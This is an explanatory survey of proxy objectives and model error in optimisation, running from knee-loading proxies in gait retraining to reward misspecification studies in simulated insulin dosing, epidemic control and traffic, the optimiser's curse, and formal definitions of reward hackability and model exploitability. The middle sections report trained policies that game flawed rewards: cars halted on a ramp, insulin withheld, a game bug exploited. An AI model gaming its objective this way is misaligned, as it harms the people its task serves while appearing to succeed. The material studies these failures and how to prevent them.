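Kutzner and colleagues asked whether the force is high when the moment is high. A designer needs to know whether the force will fall when an optimiser lowers the moment, which depends on what else the optimiser changes. In one person's ordinary walking, knee bending and muscle effort follow a familiar pattern, so the moment can be a reasonable guide to the force even though it measures neither bending nor effort. An optimiser that minimises the moment can break that pattern, because it will bend the knee more whenever this lowers the moment term by more than it raises the other terms in the cost function.

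A high correlation in ordinary walking is therefore a reason to try a proxy, but it can't replace a test of the treatment. For the man with osteoarthritis, the most useful test would have people with force-measuring implants perform medial thrust at several strengths, such as those produced by settings of 20, 15 and 10 Nm. If the inner force fell between the 20 and 15 Nm settings but not between 15 and 10 Nm, the designer would know to stop at 15 Nm. People with these implants are rare, and each design would need its own test, because the results for the shoe don't carry over to medial thrust.

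An easier precaution is to monitor the quantities that the cost function leaves out. Walter and colleagues advise teaching medial thrust with as little extra knee bending as possible, which a designer could add as a limit on the flexion moment. *Effects of Subject-Specific Robot-Guided Off-Axis Stepping Training* reports this kind of check in people who trained on a stepping machine. Their peak adduction moment fell by 33% on average, and neither the flexion moment nor the moment that twists the knee rose. This result makes a hidden increase in joint force less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a person can tense opposing muscles and squeeze the joint without changing any of these moments.

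The designer could also add muscles to the model and minimise the estimated contact force. *Alterations in Muscle Coordination to Reduce Knee Joint Loading for People with Limb Loss* gives some support for keeping the adduction moment as the simpler target. When its simulations minimised the adduction moment, with or without the flexion moment, changes in the adduction moment during level walking correlated closely with changes in the inner force, with an R² of about 0.9 or more. But those forces came from the same simulations, so the agreement depends on the muscle model being right. Minimising an estimated force brings the written objective closer to the true one, but it relies on the part of the model that is hardest to check.

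Contact force is still only a proxy for what the patient wants, which is less pain and a knee that lasts longer. Bowd and colleagues did not measure pain, though they cite recent trials in which personalised changes to foot angle reduced it. The 2026 review *Off-axis biomechanical alterations and related interventions in medial knee osteoarthritis* calls for high-quality randomised trials of gait retraining, partly because patients who learn a new walk may feel better through a placebo effect. A trial could compare a walk optimised for each patient with an equally demanding walk that leaves the moment unchanged, and track pain and cartilage for several years.

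## Reward errors in simulated insulin dosing and epidemic control

Walter and colleagues could compare the knee adduction moment with the force it stands in for because one man had a sensor inside his knee. In a simulation, an experimenter can measure everything. She can write a true objective and a second one that differs from it in a known way, train a policy on the second, and score that policy on both. Comparing the policy's score on the true objective with an ordinary policy's score shows how much damage the error did.

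The policy is trained and evaluated in the same simulator, so the simulator counts as reality and there is no model error. Any failure comes from the objective as written.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this method to study reward hacking systematically. They wrote nine wrong rewards across four simulations: cars merging onto a highway, a city during the Covid-19 pandemic, a person with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies of different sizes on each reward.

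### The simulated patient

The diabetes simulation comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020). It extends the simulator from Virginia and Padova that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor.

Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and returns the next dose. The inputs don't include meals, so the policy can detect a meal only from its effect on glucose. In later studies, an episode lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

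The patient's health score is a risk measure that medical researchers developed from glucose readings. Pan and colleagues say it reflects how likely the patient is to have an acute episode of low blood glucose.

### Nine wrong rewards

Pan and colleagues sort the reward errors they study into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the written reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. If a traffic planner cares about both journey times and the emissions caused by hard acceleration, but penalises acceleration too little, the policy will produce too much hard acceleration.

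An *ontological* error occurs when the reward uses the wrong quantity to measure the intended concept. Congestion, for example, could be measured by journey time or by average speed, and a controller can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on a highway at 30 metres per second and another car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 27. If it stops on the ramp for ever, the average is 600/21, or 28.6, so the reward for average speed is higher even though one driver never arrives. Using the knee adduction moment in place of the force inside the joint would also be an ontological error.

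In a *scope* error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The table lists all nine rewards, with the effect of training larger neural networks on them.

| Simulation | Error in the written reward | Kind | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | penalty on acceleration too small | misweighting | no fall |
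| Cars | penalty on lane changes too small | misweighting | abrupt fall |
| Cars | average speed instead of journey time | ontological | abrupt fall |
| Cars | speed measured only near the merge | scope | abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | penalty on ill health too small | misweighting | no fall |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | ontological | abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | weight on smooth movement too small | misweighting | no fall |
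| Riverraid | penalty on shooting added | ontological | no fall |
| Insulin | health risk instead of money | ontological | fall, not abrupt |

One of the four misweightings did harm, compared with three of the four ontological errors. This is weak evidence that wrong weights are safer, because the counts depend on how the errors are classified. Leaving out the political cost was classed as an ontological error, but it is the same as giving that cost a weight of zero. If it were classed as a misweighting, two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors would have done harm.

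The second Riverraid reward shows that a wrong reward can be harmless. The policy earned this reward by staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Surviving longer therefore increased both rewards.

### Stronger optimisation, worse results

The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. For five of the nine rewards, the larger networks scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

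When rewarded for average speed, smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway and slightly slowed the other cars, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Keeping a car still takes few parameters, so the smaller networks could probably have represented this policy too. Size may have mattered mainly because larger networks were easier to train well.

Pan and colleagues also classified policies as acceptable or problematic by true reward, leaving out the doubtful ones. They judged 7 of the 23 policies trained on average speed problematic, and 6 of the 13 trained without the political cost. The acceptable policy they chose as a standard for the average-speed case had a single hidden layer of four units. These counts depend on which network sizes they trained, but they show that the same reward can produce both acceptable and harmful policies.

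Optimisation can become stronger in other ways. When the simulated cars could control their acceleration more finely, the written reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing for infection in the simulated epidemic gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but as training went on the true reward rose at first and then declined. A designer who tests a reward by varying only one of these factors may therefore miss a failure that another would reveal.

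The sudden falls are a problem for anyone who tests a modest controller before building a more capable one, because extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted continued success.

A high correlation between the written and true rewards also doesn't give much protection. Pan and colleagues ran trained policies 30 times each and found that the two rewards usually rose and fell together, even where training had lowered the true reward. Only the average-speed reward had a negative correlation with the true reward. As with knee moments in ordinary walking, a correlation within one policy's runs doesn't show what happens when an optimiser changes the policy.

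### An insulin reward that counts money

In Pan and colleagues' insulin experiment, the controller was rewarded for lowering health risk, but the true objective was to minimise the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

At these prices, preventing one visit would save enough to buy about 4,200 units. This calculation leaves out the harm of the episode itself. Many patients would consider a safer but more expensive treatment an improvement, and it counts as a failure here only because the experimenters defined the true objective as monetary cost.

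*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator but reverses the roles of the written reward and the true objective. In this more worrying error, the written reward prioritises saving money on insulin, while the true objective is low health risk.

Training starts from a reference policy that imitates a conventional feedback controller. Under that policy, the two rewards are positively correlated. A likely reason is that high glucose requires large doses, so treatment often costs more when the patient is at greater risk. Someone who looked only at ordinary treatment could therefore believe that cheaper treatment was also better for the patient.

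Smaller doses then score better in the optimisation because the saving is immediate, while glucose takes time to rise. No single dose has to look strange. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are only slightly lower than the reference policy's, yet whose patient typically has glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small shortfalls add up over 288 decisions a day.

The optimiser should stop cutting spending when glucose rises, but it continues because the written reward gives rising glucose too little weight. The correlation that made the reward look reasonable then disappears, because low spending now accompanies high risk.

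Adding medical bills to the reward may not help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the written reward in this simulation as covering hospital visits as well as insulin, and the trained policy still sacrifices the patient's health. If the bills are for episodes of low glucose, like those that Pan and colleagues priced, withholding insulin saves money on both insulin and treatment, because too much insulin causes such episodes. The designer would also have to price the harm of high glucose, much of which appears years later.

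### Restrictions while infections are low

The epidemic simulator moves people through four stages: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Its population and infection rates come from data on Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy receives test results but not the true number of infections, and it can raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which have five levels.

The true objective combines public health, the economy and political cost. The written reward leaves out political cost and penalises only infections and the severity of restrictions. Because the reward already penalises restrictions, it is not obvious why leaving out political cost should lead to restrictions at the wrong time.

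This is because early action can improve both of the remaining terms in the written reward. Suppose infections double every week without restrictions and halve every week with them. A city that imposes restrictions at 10 infections has fewer than one after four weeks. A city that waits until there are 80 needs seven weeks of restrictions to get that low, and more people fall ill.

The larger networks imposed restrictions sooner than the smaller ones and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people lived under strict rules when they could see few signs of disease, which Pan and colleagues expect to cause unrest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a more extreme case, in which the trained policy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

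Whether this is a failure depends on how much weight public consent deserves, and a health official might well defend the early restrictions. The simulator may also overstate their benefits, because in it the level of restrictions directly changes how people behave. If resentment led real people to ignore the rules, infections would rise and the policy would do badly even on the objectives it was trained to optimise.

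### The size of the losses

In each simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the true reward of the reference policy, a policy trained on the wrong reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. The figures are medians of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better. The last column, calculated from the others, is the loss from using the wrong reward divided by the gain available from using the right one.

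| Simulation | Reference policy | Trained on wrong reward | Trained on true reward | Loss ÷ available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Cars (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |

In all three cases, the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy. The insulin result was very consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 thousand across runs. In the epidemic the standard deviation was 6.86, so the damage varied a good deal between runs.

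The ratio for the cars needs some caution because it depends on how long the simulation runs. A car that never leaves the ramp adds waiting time until the simulation stops, so a longer run would have given a larger loss. The insulin figure is easier to interpret because a patient whose glucose stays out of range does accumulate risk.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the insulin, epidemic and traffic simulations. The insulin and epidemic failures both recurred with much less training. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the insulin policy for 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions. The later study used 150 rounds of 10,000, or 3% as many decisions in total, so finding the fault did not require an enormous search.

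The later study, however, built largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code, so its agreement with them is more a repetition than an independent test. Researchers continue to test new remedies in this set-up. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy and compare their method with the earlier one in five simulations where policies can hack the reward.

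### When ending early pays

The length of an episode can also cause a reward error. Many simulations stop when the patient dies or glucose leaves a permitted range. If every step has a penalty, stopping early avoids the penalties for the remaining steps.

Suppose each step costs 5. A policy that keeps the patient alive for 100 steps scores −500, while one that fails at step 10 scores −50. To make survival the better choice, the failure must cost more than 450 extra. In general, with a cost of c per step and an episode of N steps, a failure at step k needs

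    penalty for failure  >  c × (N − k)

A failure penalty of 460 is large enough at step 10 but not at step 1, where failing avoids 99 steps and a total loss of 495. The loss per step also depends on how well the policy controls glucose. Early in training, the policy may control glucose so badly that it loses 20 per step, and failing at step 10 would then avoid a loss of 1,800. The designer therefore has to base the penalty on the worst behaviour she still wants the policy to prefer to failure.

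Kwon and colleagues make their penalty for failure grow with the number of steps remaining. In the example, any rate above 5 per remaining step makes failure worse than survival at every point. The designer therefore no longer has to work out when the policy might fail, but still has to choose a rate above the highest cost per step.

*An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simpler, fixed penalty, ending the episode with a reward of −100 if glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 200. Otherwise, the policy loses 1 point at each step when glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising, or above 150 and still rising. Overdosing is penalised separately. Ignoring the overdosing penalty, 100 bad steps lose as many points as failure. A policy that controls glucose well gains nothing by triggering failure, but a poor one with more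 than 100 bad steps ahead of it might.

If training episodes always stop at these limits, the policy also gets no training in recovering from readings of 65 or 210, which are ordinary for a person with diabetes.

The rewards assigned after failure also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* sets all rewards to zero from the simulated patient's death until the end of the episode. If the reward is negative health risk, zero is the best reward a living patient could get. Death therefore needs its own large penalty, or the total will count the days after it as days of perfect health.

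Discounting can weaken even a large penalty. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, and Laidlaw and colleagues multiplied them by 0.99 for each step of delay. With five-minute steps, a penalty two days ahead keeps only 0.3% of its weight, so a penalty of 1,000 counts as about 3, while an immediate saving on insulin counts in full. The designer needs to check that the harm from a bad dose comes soon enough to carry some weight in training.

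She could avoid negative totals by rewarding survival. If she adds 6 to the reward at every step in the first example, surviving 100 steps scores 100 and failing at step 10 scores 10. If all episodes had the same length, the addition would not change how policies rank. Kwon and colleagues include a small bonus of this kind, 0.2 per step, when glucose is between 90 and 140 and the patient has no insulin bolus, meal or exercise.

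Rewarding survival can also lead a policy to prolong the episode without doing the task. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. They earned a high reward for staying alive and not shooting.

### Errors made on purpose

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the researchers deliberately wrote the wrong rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that they chose their training settings mainly so that the policy would optimise the written reward properly and reward hacking would occur, because they needed it to test ways of preventing it.

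A simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows how much the settings can matter. A robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the written reward function also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The robot exploited the sprinkler when training began from a random policy, but not when it began from the reference policy.

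The experiments therefore show what a reward error can lead to when optimisation is strong, but five harmful rewards out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers make such errors in practice. Better evidence on that comes from rewards that researchers meant to work, such as those in the 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Their review checked the rewards for faults but did not measure the harm they caused.

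Some of the invented errors are also more believable than others. A planner could easily choose average speed, a natural measure of traffic flow. Few doctors would approve an insulin controller whose main aim was to save money, although an insurer might add a cost term and give it too much weight.

A fairer test would give the simulated patient to engineers who didn't know the study's purpose and ask each to write a reward. The experimenters would train a policy on each reward and score the policy on a health objective that the engineers had agreed to but could not optimise directly. The share of policies that did worse than an ordinary controller would be a direct estimate of how often this kind of failure happens.

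## How an optimiser exploits errors in the model

Pan and colleagues' experiments did not include model error. A model fitted to a real patient always has some, and optimisation tends to lead the controller to where that error is largest.

### Where a fitted model goes wrong

Fitting can determine only what the recordings reveal. To locate a joint's axis, the software estimates the centre of the arc that skin markers trace as the joint bends. If the knee bends through 60 degrees, the path of a marker 40 cm away departs from a straight line by up to 54 mm. This falls to 9 mm for 25 degrees and 1.5 mm for 10. In Hammond and colleagues' fitted model of the man who had had a stroke, the leg markers were still typically 3–4 mm out of place, which would hide the curve of a 10-degree arc.

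Hammond and colleagues warn that fitting a joint that moves through less than about 25 degrees can produce an anatomically impossible result, so they left the joint just below the man's ankle at its generic setting. Salati and colleagues later fitted that joint using extra recordings in which he moved individual joints.

Other quantities stay uncertain however much the patient moves. A muscle's force depends on its strength multiplied by its activation, which the software estimates by scaling the recorded electrical signal. If a muscle produces 200 N during a recording, its strength could be 1,000 N with an activation of 0.2, or 500 N with an activation of 0.4. Both fit the recording. If a treatment needs 600 N, a 1,000 N muscle can supply it at an activation of 0.6, but a 500 N muscle cannot. Hammond and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fixing each muscle's strength with a published formula,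 so an error in the formula affects every design that requires more force than the patient used in the laboratory.

The simulated forces between foot and ground respond to foot movements smaller than the cameras can measure. If the man's weight of 790 N compressed the springs under the simulated sole by 8 mm, pressing one millimetre further would add about 100 N. A solver could therefore change the force greatly with a movement that no therapist could see or teach.

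The simulated treatment introduces more errors, such as the simplified bone cut in Salati and colleagues' knee simulation. Their stimulation plan for the stroke patient strengthens his weak muscle signals and assumes that he will then correct the overactive ones himself, which they say a severe impairment might prevent. The plan also stimulates whole groups of muscles, but most clinical stimulators can be programmed for at most eight muscles. The software doesn't model fatigue, so a plan that works for one stride may be too tiring over a longer walk.

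A person may adapt to the treatment, a problem economists know as the Lucas critique. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains, Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that policies based on an estimated model can fail when people change their behaviour in response. Recordings made before treatment contain little information about how the person will adapt. Hammond and colleagues are collecting data before and after pelvic cancer surgery, and want the software to predict several known outcomes reliably before anyone uses it to plan an operation.

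### Why the best design lies outside the data

According to Hammond and colleagues, optimal solutions often lie outside the range of the data used to build a model. One reason is that a treatment aims at a movement the patient does not currently make. Another is that the data correct the model's errors only within the range they cover.

Suppose the true benefit of electrical stimulation at strength x is 10x − x². An engineer measures it at strengths 0, 1 and 2, gets benefits of 0, 9 and 16, and fits a straight line:

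    predicted benefit = 8x + 0.33

The line is within 0.67 of all three measurements. If the equipment allows strengths up to 10, an optimiser using the line will choose 10, where the predicted benefit is 80 but the true benefit is zero. The true benefit is highest at a strength of 5, where it is 25.

Hammond and colleagues prefer physics-based models for this reason. Nobody has data on how a patient walks after a treatment he hasn't received, and machine-learned models generally extrapolate poorly, whereas the laws of motion still hold when the walk changes. One of the glucose networks that Ibrahim and colleagues tested supports this view, since it responded to insulin in the wrong direction until its training included some physiology.

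However, physical laws make up only part of a walking model. Newton's laws give the joint moments that a new movement requires, but the muscle forces come from fitted curves and simplifying assumptions. For example, the fitting assumes that muscles work mainly in the range where they grow stronger as they lengthen. If a patient's muscle is already near the top of that range, a design that lengthens it further could increase its force in the model but reduce it in the patient. Hammond and colleagues present their preference as a design principle and do not test it against a learned model.

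### The optimiser's curse

Even purely random errors mislead an optimiser. Suppose a designer compares several treatments that would all help the patient equally. Her simulation estimates each benefit with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is too high:

| Treatments compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
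|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If two treatments are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four. The higher estimate is therefore too high by 0.5 on average.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the equivalent result for costs, where the lowest estimate tends to be too low, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

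The table shows the worst case for a given number of treatments. When a solver makes small changes to one walk, the designs it compares share most of their errors, so a million of them may produce no more overestimation than a few dozen designs with independent errors.

When all the treatments are equally good, overestimation makes the forecast wrong, but the patient loses nothing from the choice of treatment. *Valuing Winners* treats overestimation and *regret*, the shortfall from the best available choice, as separate problems with different best corrections.

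Regret arises when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar treatment has a true benefit of 10, estimated with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a true benefit of 9, estimated with a standard deviation of 5. The worse treatment looks better 42% of the time. If the designer compares the familiar treatment with ten such unfamiliar ones, one of the ten looks best about 99% of the time. A wide search therefore favours the treatments about which the model is least certain, which are usually those furthest from the data.

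One precaution is to choose the design with one model and evaluate it with another, fitted to separate data. This removes the effect of independent random errors, but not the effect of errors that both models share. In the stimulation example, a second engineer could repeat the three measurements, fit a new straight line and again predict a benefit of 80 at full strength.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied this problem in policies that choose an action for each individual. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, and all but two estimated the gains with a model. The usual justifications for these estimates were that the model was accurate and stable, that actions in the data were assigned at random, that the type of model was flexible enough to represent the truth,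 and that the policy was chosen and evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which all of these conditions hold and the estimate still shows an arbitrarily large false gain.

One cause of model error is *regularisation*, which keeps a model from fitting noise by pulling its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias may be small and stable across the historical cases but large for the cases that a new policy creates.

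The same paper also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions where no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. The standard method still reported a gain of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies had reported from real data. The published gains could still be real. After seeing the criticism, one of the research groups made new estimates without a model and established gains.

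Those estimates are possible when past decisions were partly random, because an analyst can use the cases where the actual decision matched the one the new policy would have made. There are no such cases for a patient who has never walked in the new way, so the only way to evaluate it without depending on a model is to have him try it.

### Reversing the order of two policies

An overestimate does no harm if the best policy still ranks first, so theorists have studied when an error changes the ranking of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts their definition to models. In both papers, J is the average total reward, and π and π′ are two policies.

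    Rewards R and R′ are hackable if, in the same environment, some π and π′ give
        J(π, R) > J(π′, R)    and    J(π′, R′) > J(π, R′)

    Models T and T′ are exploitable if, with the same reward, some π and π′ give
        J(π, T) > J(π′, T)    and    J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′)

The unprimed reward or model can be the true one and the primed one its substitute. Both definitions require only that a reversed pair of policies exists, and an optimiser may never come across that pair.

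Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any gain in the counted rooms is then at least 1, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned loses at most 1, so a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

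That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, with a probability of 50%, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with a probability of 40%. The proxy values are 0.5 for the first policy and 0.4 for the second, but the true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer can adjust the probability of every action slightly and independently, two rewards that are not constant can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. Each reward increases fastest in some direction in the space of policies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score doesn't prevent this, because small adjustments are still possible among them.

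The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. There is always a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small technical condition that the original proof needed. The result applies to a clinician choosing among four gaits, although the theorem doesn't identify which proxy is safe.

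Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it takes into account policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. An optimiser of the proxy would be unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

### From rewards to models

The proof for rewards does not carry over directly to models, because the total reward is proportional to the rewards but depends on the model's probabilities in a more complicated way, since an early change affects everything after it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses the shape of the total reward as a function of the policy, and reaches the same conclusion. On any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction, two models that rank policies differently must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders,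 unless one of the models gives every policy the same value.

The paper also shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Suppose π scores higher than π′ under the true model but lower under the faulty one. We can keep the true model and define a new reward that scores each action in each state according to how much more often π′ takes it than π does. π′ then scores higher than π, so the new reward reverses their ranking without any error in the model.

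The reverse translation can fail. For example, a machine might have two buttons, with one reward given for pressing the left button and the other for pressing the right. The two rewards are hackable, but neither depends on the machine's state, so no error in predicting the state could change the ranking.

The reassuring theorem about rewards for finite lists of policies has no general counterpart for models. This is less worrying than it sounds, because exploitation is impossible in the paper's counterexample. Every possible model of that task ranks its three policies in the same order, so no model can differ in its ranking, with or without reversing a pair. Whether a short list of treatments is safe has to be settled case by case.

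### Right 99% of the time

An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs shows how an accurate model can rank two options in the wrong order. A patient can walk with gait A or gait B and earns 1 point for every step he begins on his feet. In reality, he never falls with gait A, while gait B carries a 1% risk of a fall at each step, and a fall ends the walk. The model swaps these two risks. Its probabilities for the next step are never wrong by more than one percentage point, but an optimiser using it will choose gait B.

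The loss depends on how far ahead the points count. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, the *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps when γ is 0.9. Gait A is worth h, and gait B is worth h/(1 + 0.01(h − 1)).

| Effective horizon | True value of A | True value of B | Loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 100 steps | 100 | 50.3 | 50% |
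| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 91.0 | 91% |

The model reverses the order at every horizon in the table. The resulting loss is small at 10 steps and nearly total at 1,000.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this dependence to define a milder kind of safety. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they reverse a pair of policies and each model sees a difference of more than ε between them. Let δ be the largest difference between the models' probabilities for what happens next, over all states and actions. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε on both sides as long as the effective horizon is at most

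    H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 point, this *safe horizon* is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101 steps, so a model 100 times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far. The horizon grows much faster with accuracy if the tolerance is a fixed share of the total. In the two-gait example, a 10% loss corresponds to a horizon of about 12 steps when δ is 0.01 and about 1,100 when it is 0.0001.

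The formula bounds the loss for the worst possible arrangement of errors, and actual losses can be much smaller. The paper compares two exploitable pairs of models in a three-state task with γ = 0.9, where the location of the errors mattered more than their maximum size, δ. The largest reversal was 0.66 in the pair with δ = 0.81, and 4.35 in the pair with δ = 0.64. The formula's bound was above 8.5 for both pairs.

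The formula is also hard to apply to a body. The theorems cover systems with a finite number of states, while joint angles and glucose vary continuously. A walking model usually predicts a single next position, and δ treats any two different predictions as complete disagreement. A model wrong by a tenth of a millimetre would therefore have δ = 1 and, with a tolerance of 1 point, a safe horizon of 2 steps. A useful version would have to measure how far apart the predictions are.

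None of these results gives the probability that an optimiser will reach a reversed pair, or the loss to expect if it does. Both depend on the task, the search and the particular errors.

### Radiotherapy, feedback and planning

In radiotherapy, planning software adjusts the intensities of many narrow beams to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the tissue around it. The search needs thousands of dose calculations, which makes a fast approximate method attractive. Suppose the fast method predicts that its chosen plan gives the tumour 60 units, but an accurate calculation gives 56, and the best plan under the accurate method would have given 59 within the same limits. The prediction is 4 units too high, and the tumour receives 3 units less than it would have under the best plan.

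Recalculating the dose at the end corrects the predicted dose but leaves the patient with the inferior plan. Jeraj, Keall and Siebers (2002), in *The effect of dose calculation accuracy on inverse treatment planning*, called the error in the predicted dose the systematic error and the error in the optimised plan the convergence error. They found that the convergence error varied strongly with the objective and was only weakly related to the systematic error. A planner therefore can't infer how much worse the plan is from the accuracy of the dose calculation alone.

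Feedback may not solve the problem, even though a controller that keeps measuring can correct its mistakes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed this for a controller that is exactly optimal for a linear model with random disturbances, noisy measurements and a quadratic cost. Engineers had hoped that optimality would make the controller somewhat tolerant of errors in the model.

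Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two states. Its controller depends on two settings: the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and the size of disturbances relative to measurement noise. With both at 5, the system becomes unstable if the control's effect is over 4% stronger than the model predicts. With both at 60, the limit is 1%, and it shrinks towards zero as the settings rise. Asking for tighter control therefore makes the optimal controller more dependent on the model, and a muscle strength taken from a general formula will rarely be accurate to 1%.

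Optimising on an imperfect model often helps, and some optimal controllers are less fragile. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested a planner that uses a learned model to improve the actions suggested by a trained policy. Like other forms of model predictive control, it replans at every step. It adjusts each of five possible action sequences once to raise its predicted reward, then chooses the best. Each plan covers three steps, and the planner uses a learned estimate for all the reward after that.

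In three of four simulated tasks, planning with the model gave a higher average score than the policy alone. The score rose from 564 to 596 for swinging up a jointed pendulum, from 458 to 531 for a running humanoid, and from 2,117 to 4,348 for a reaching task. In the fourth task, pressing a button, the success rate fell from 100% to 67%. There were only three training runs, and the spread of the button-pressing results is consistent with one complete failure and two complete successes. The model was therefore good enough to improve on the policy in three tasks, but its errors may have caused the planner to fail in one run of the fourth.

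Planning further ahead or adjusting the actions more often did not always help, and in some tasks it lowered the score. Spieler and Behnke suggest that model errors may be the reason, especially when the plan is longer than the sequences used to train the model. That would agree with the safe-horizon result, but they did not isolate the cause.

A larger search was not always worse. A standard planner that evaluates the model 9,216 times per decision did worse than their planner, which evaluates it 15 times, when both used one learned model and policy, but better when both used another. The two planners also search in different ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the amount of search.

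Even a three-step plan depends on predictions about the distant future, because the planner adds an estimate of later reward to the end of every plan. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that one of the two systems they built on overestimates this reward. An action can therefore look good because of an error about the hundreds of steps that follow, even when the first three are predicted accurately.

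## Methods that limit exploitation of rewards and models

Optimising on one fitted model assumes its parameters are correct, even when other parameters would match the recordings equally well. A designer can guard against this by fitting the model several times and looking for a treatment that works on all the fits. This helps only with model error. If the written objective is wrong, the treatment will be optimised for the wrong goal on every fit.

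### Several fits instead of one

Suppose an engineer is planning muscle stimulation for a man who walks slowly after a stroke. The recordings leave his muscle strengths uncertain, so she makes five model fits with different strengths, known as an *ensemble*. The table gives the gain in walking speed, in centimetres per second, that each fit predicts for two stimulation designs. The bold design is the best that the solver found on fit 1.

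| Design | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 | Fit 4 | Fit 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 16 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Dull | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.7 |

On fit 1 the bold design gains twice as much as the dull one, and it still has a slightly better average over all five. A *pessimistic* score subtracts a penalty where the fits disagree:

    score = average − λ × standard deviation

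With λ = 1, the bold design scores 3.5 and the dull one 7.3. The dull design scores higher for any λ above 0.21. It also scores higher, 7 to 3, if the engineer compares the designs by their worst fits.

The effect of this caution depends on which fit is closest to the truth. With the dull design, the man loses 8 cm/s if it is fit 1 and gains 4 cm/s if it is fit 4. The recordings can't determine λ, because it expresses how much possible benefit the engineer is willing to give up for protection.

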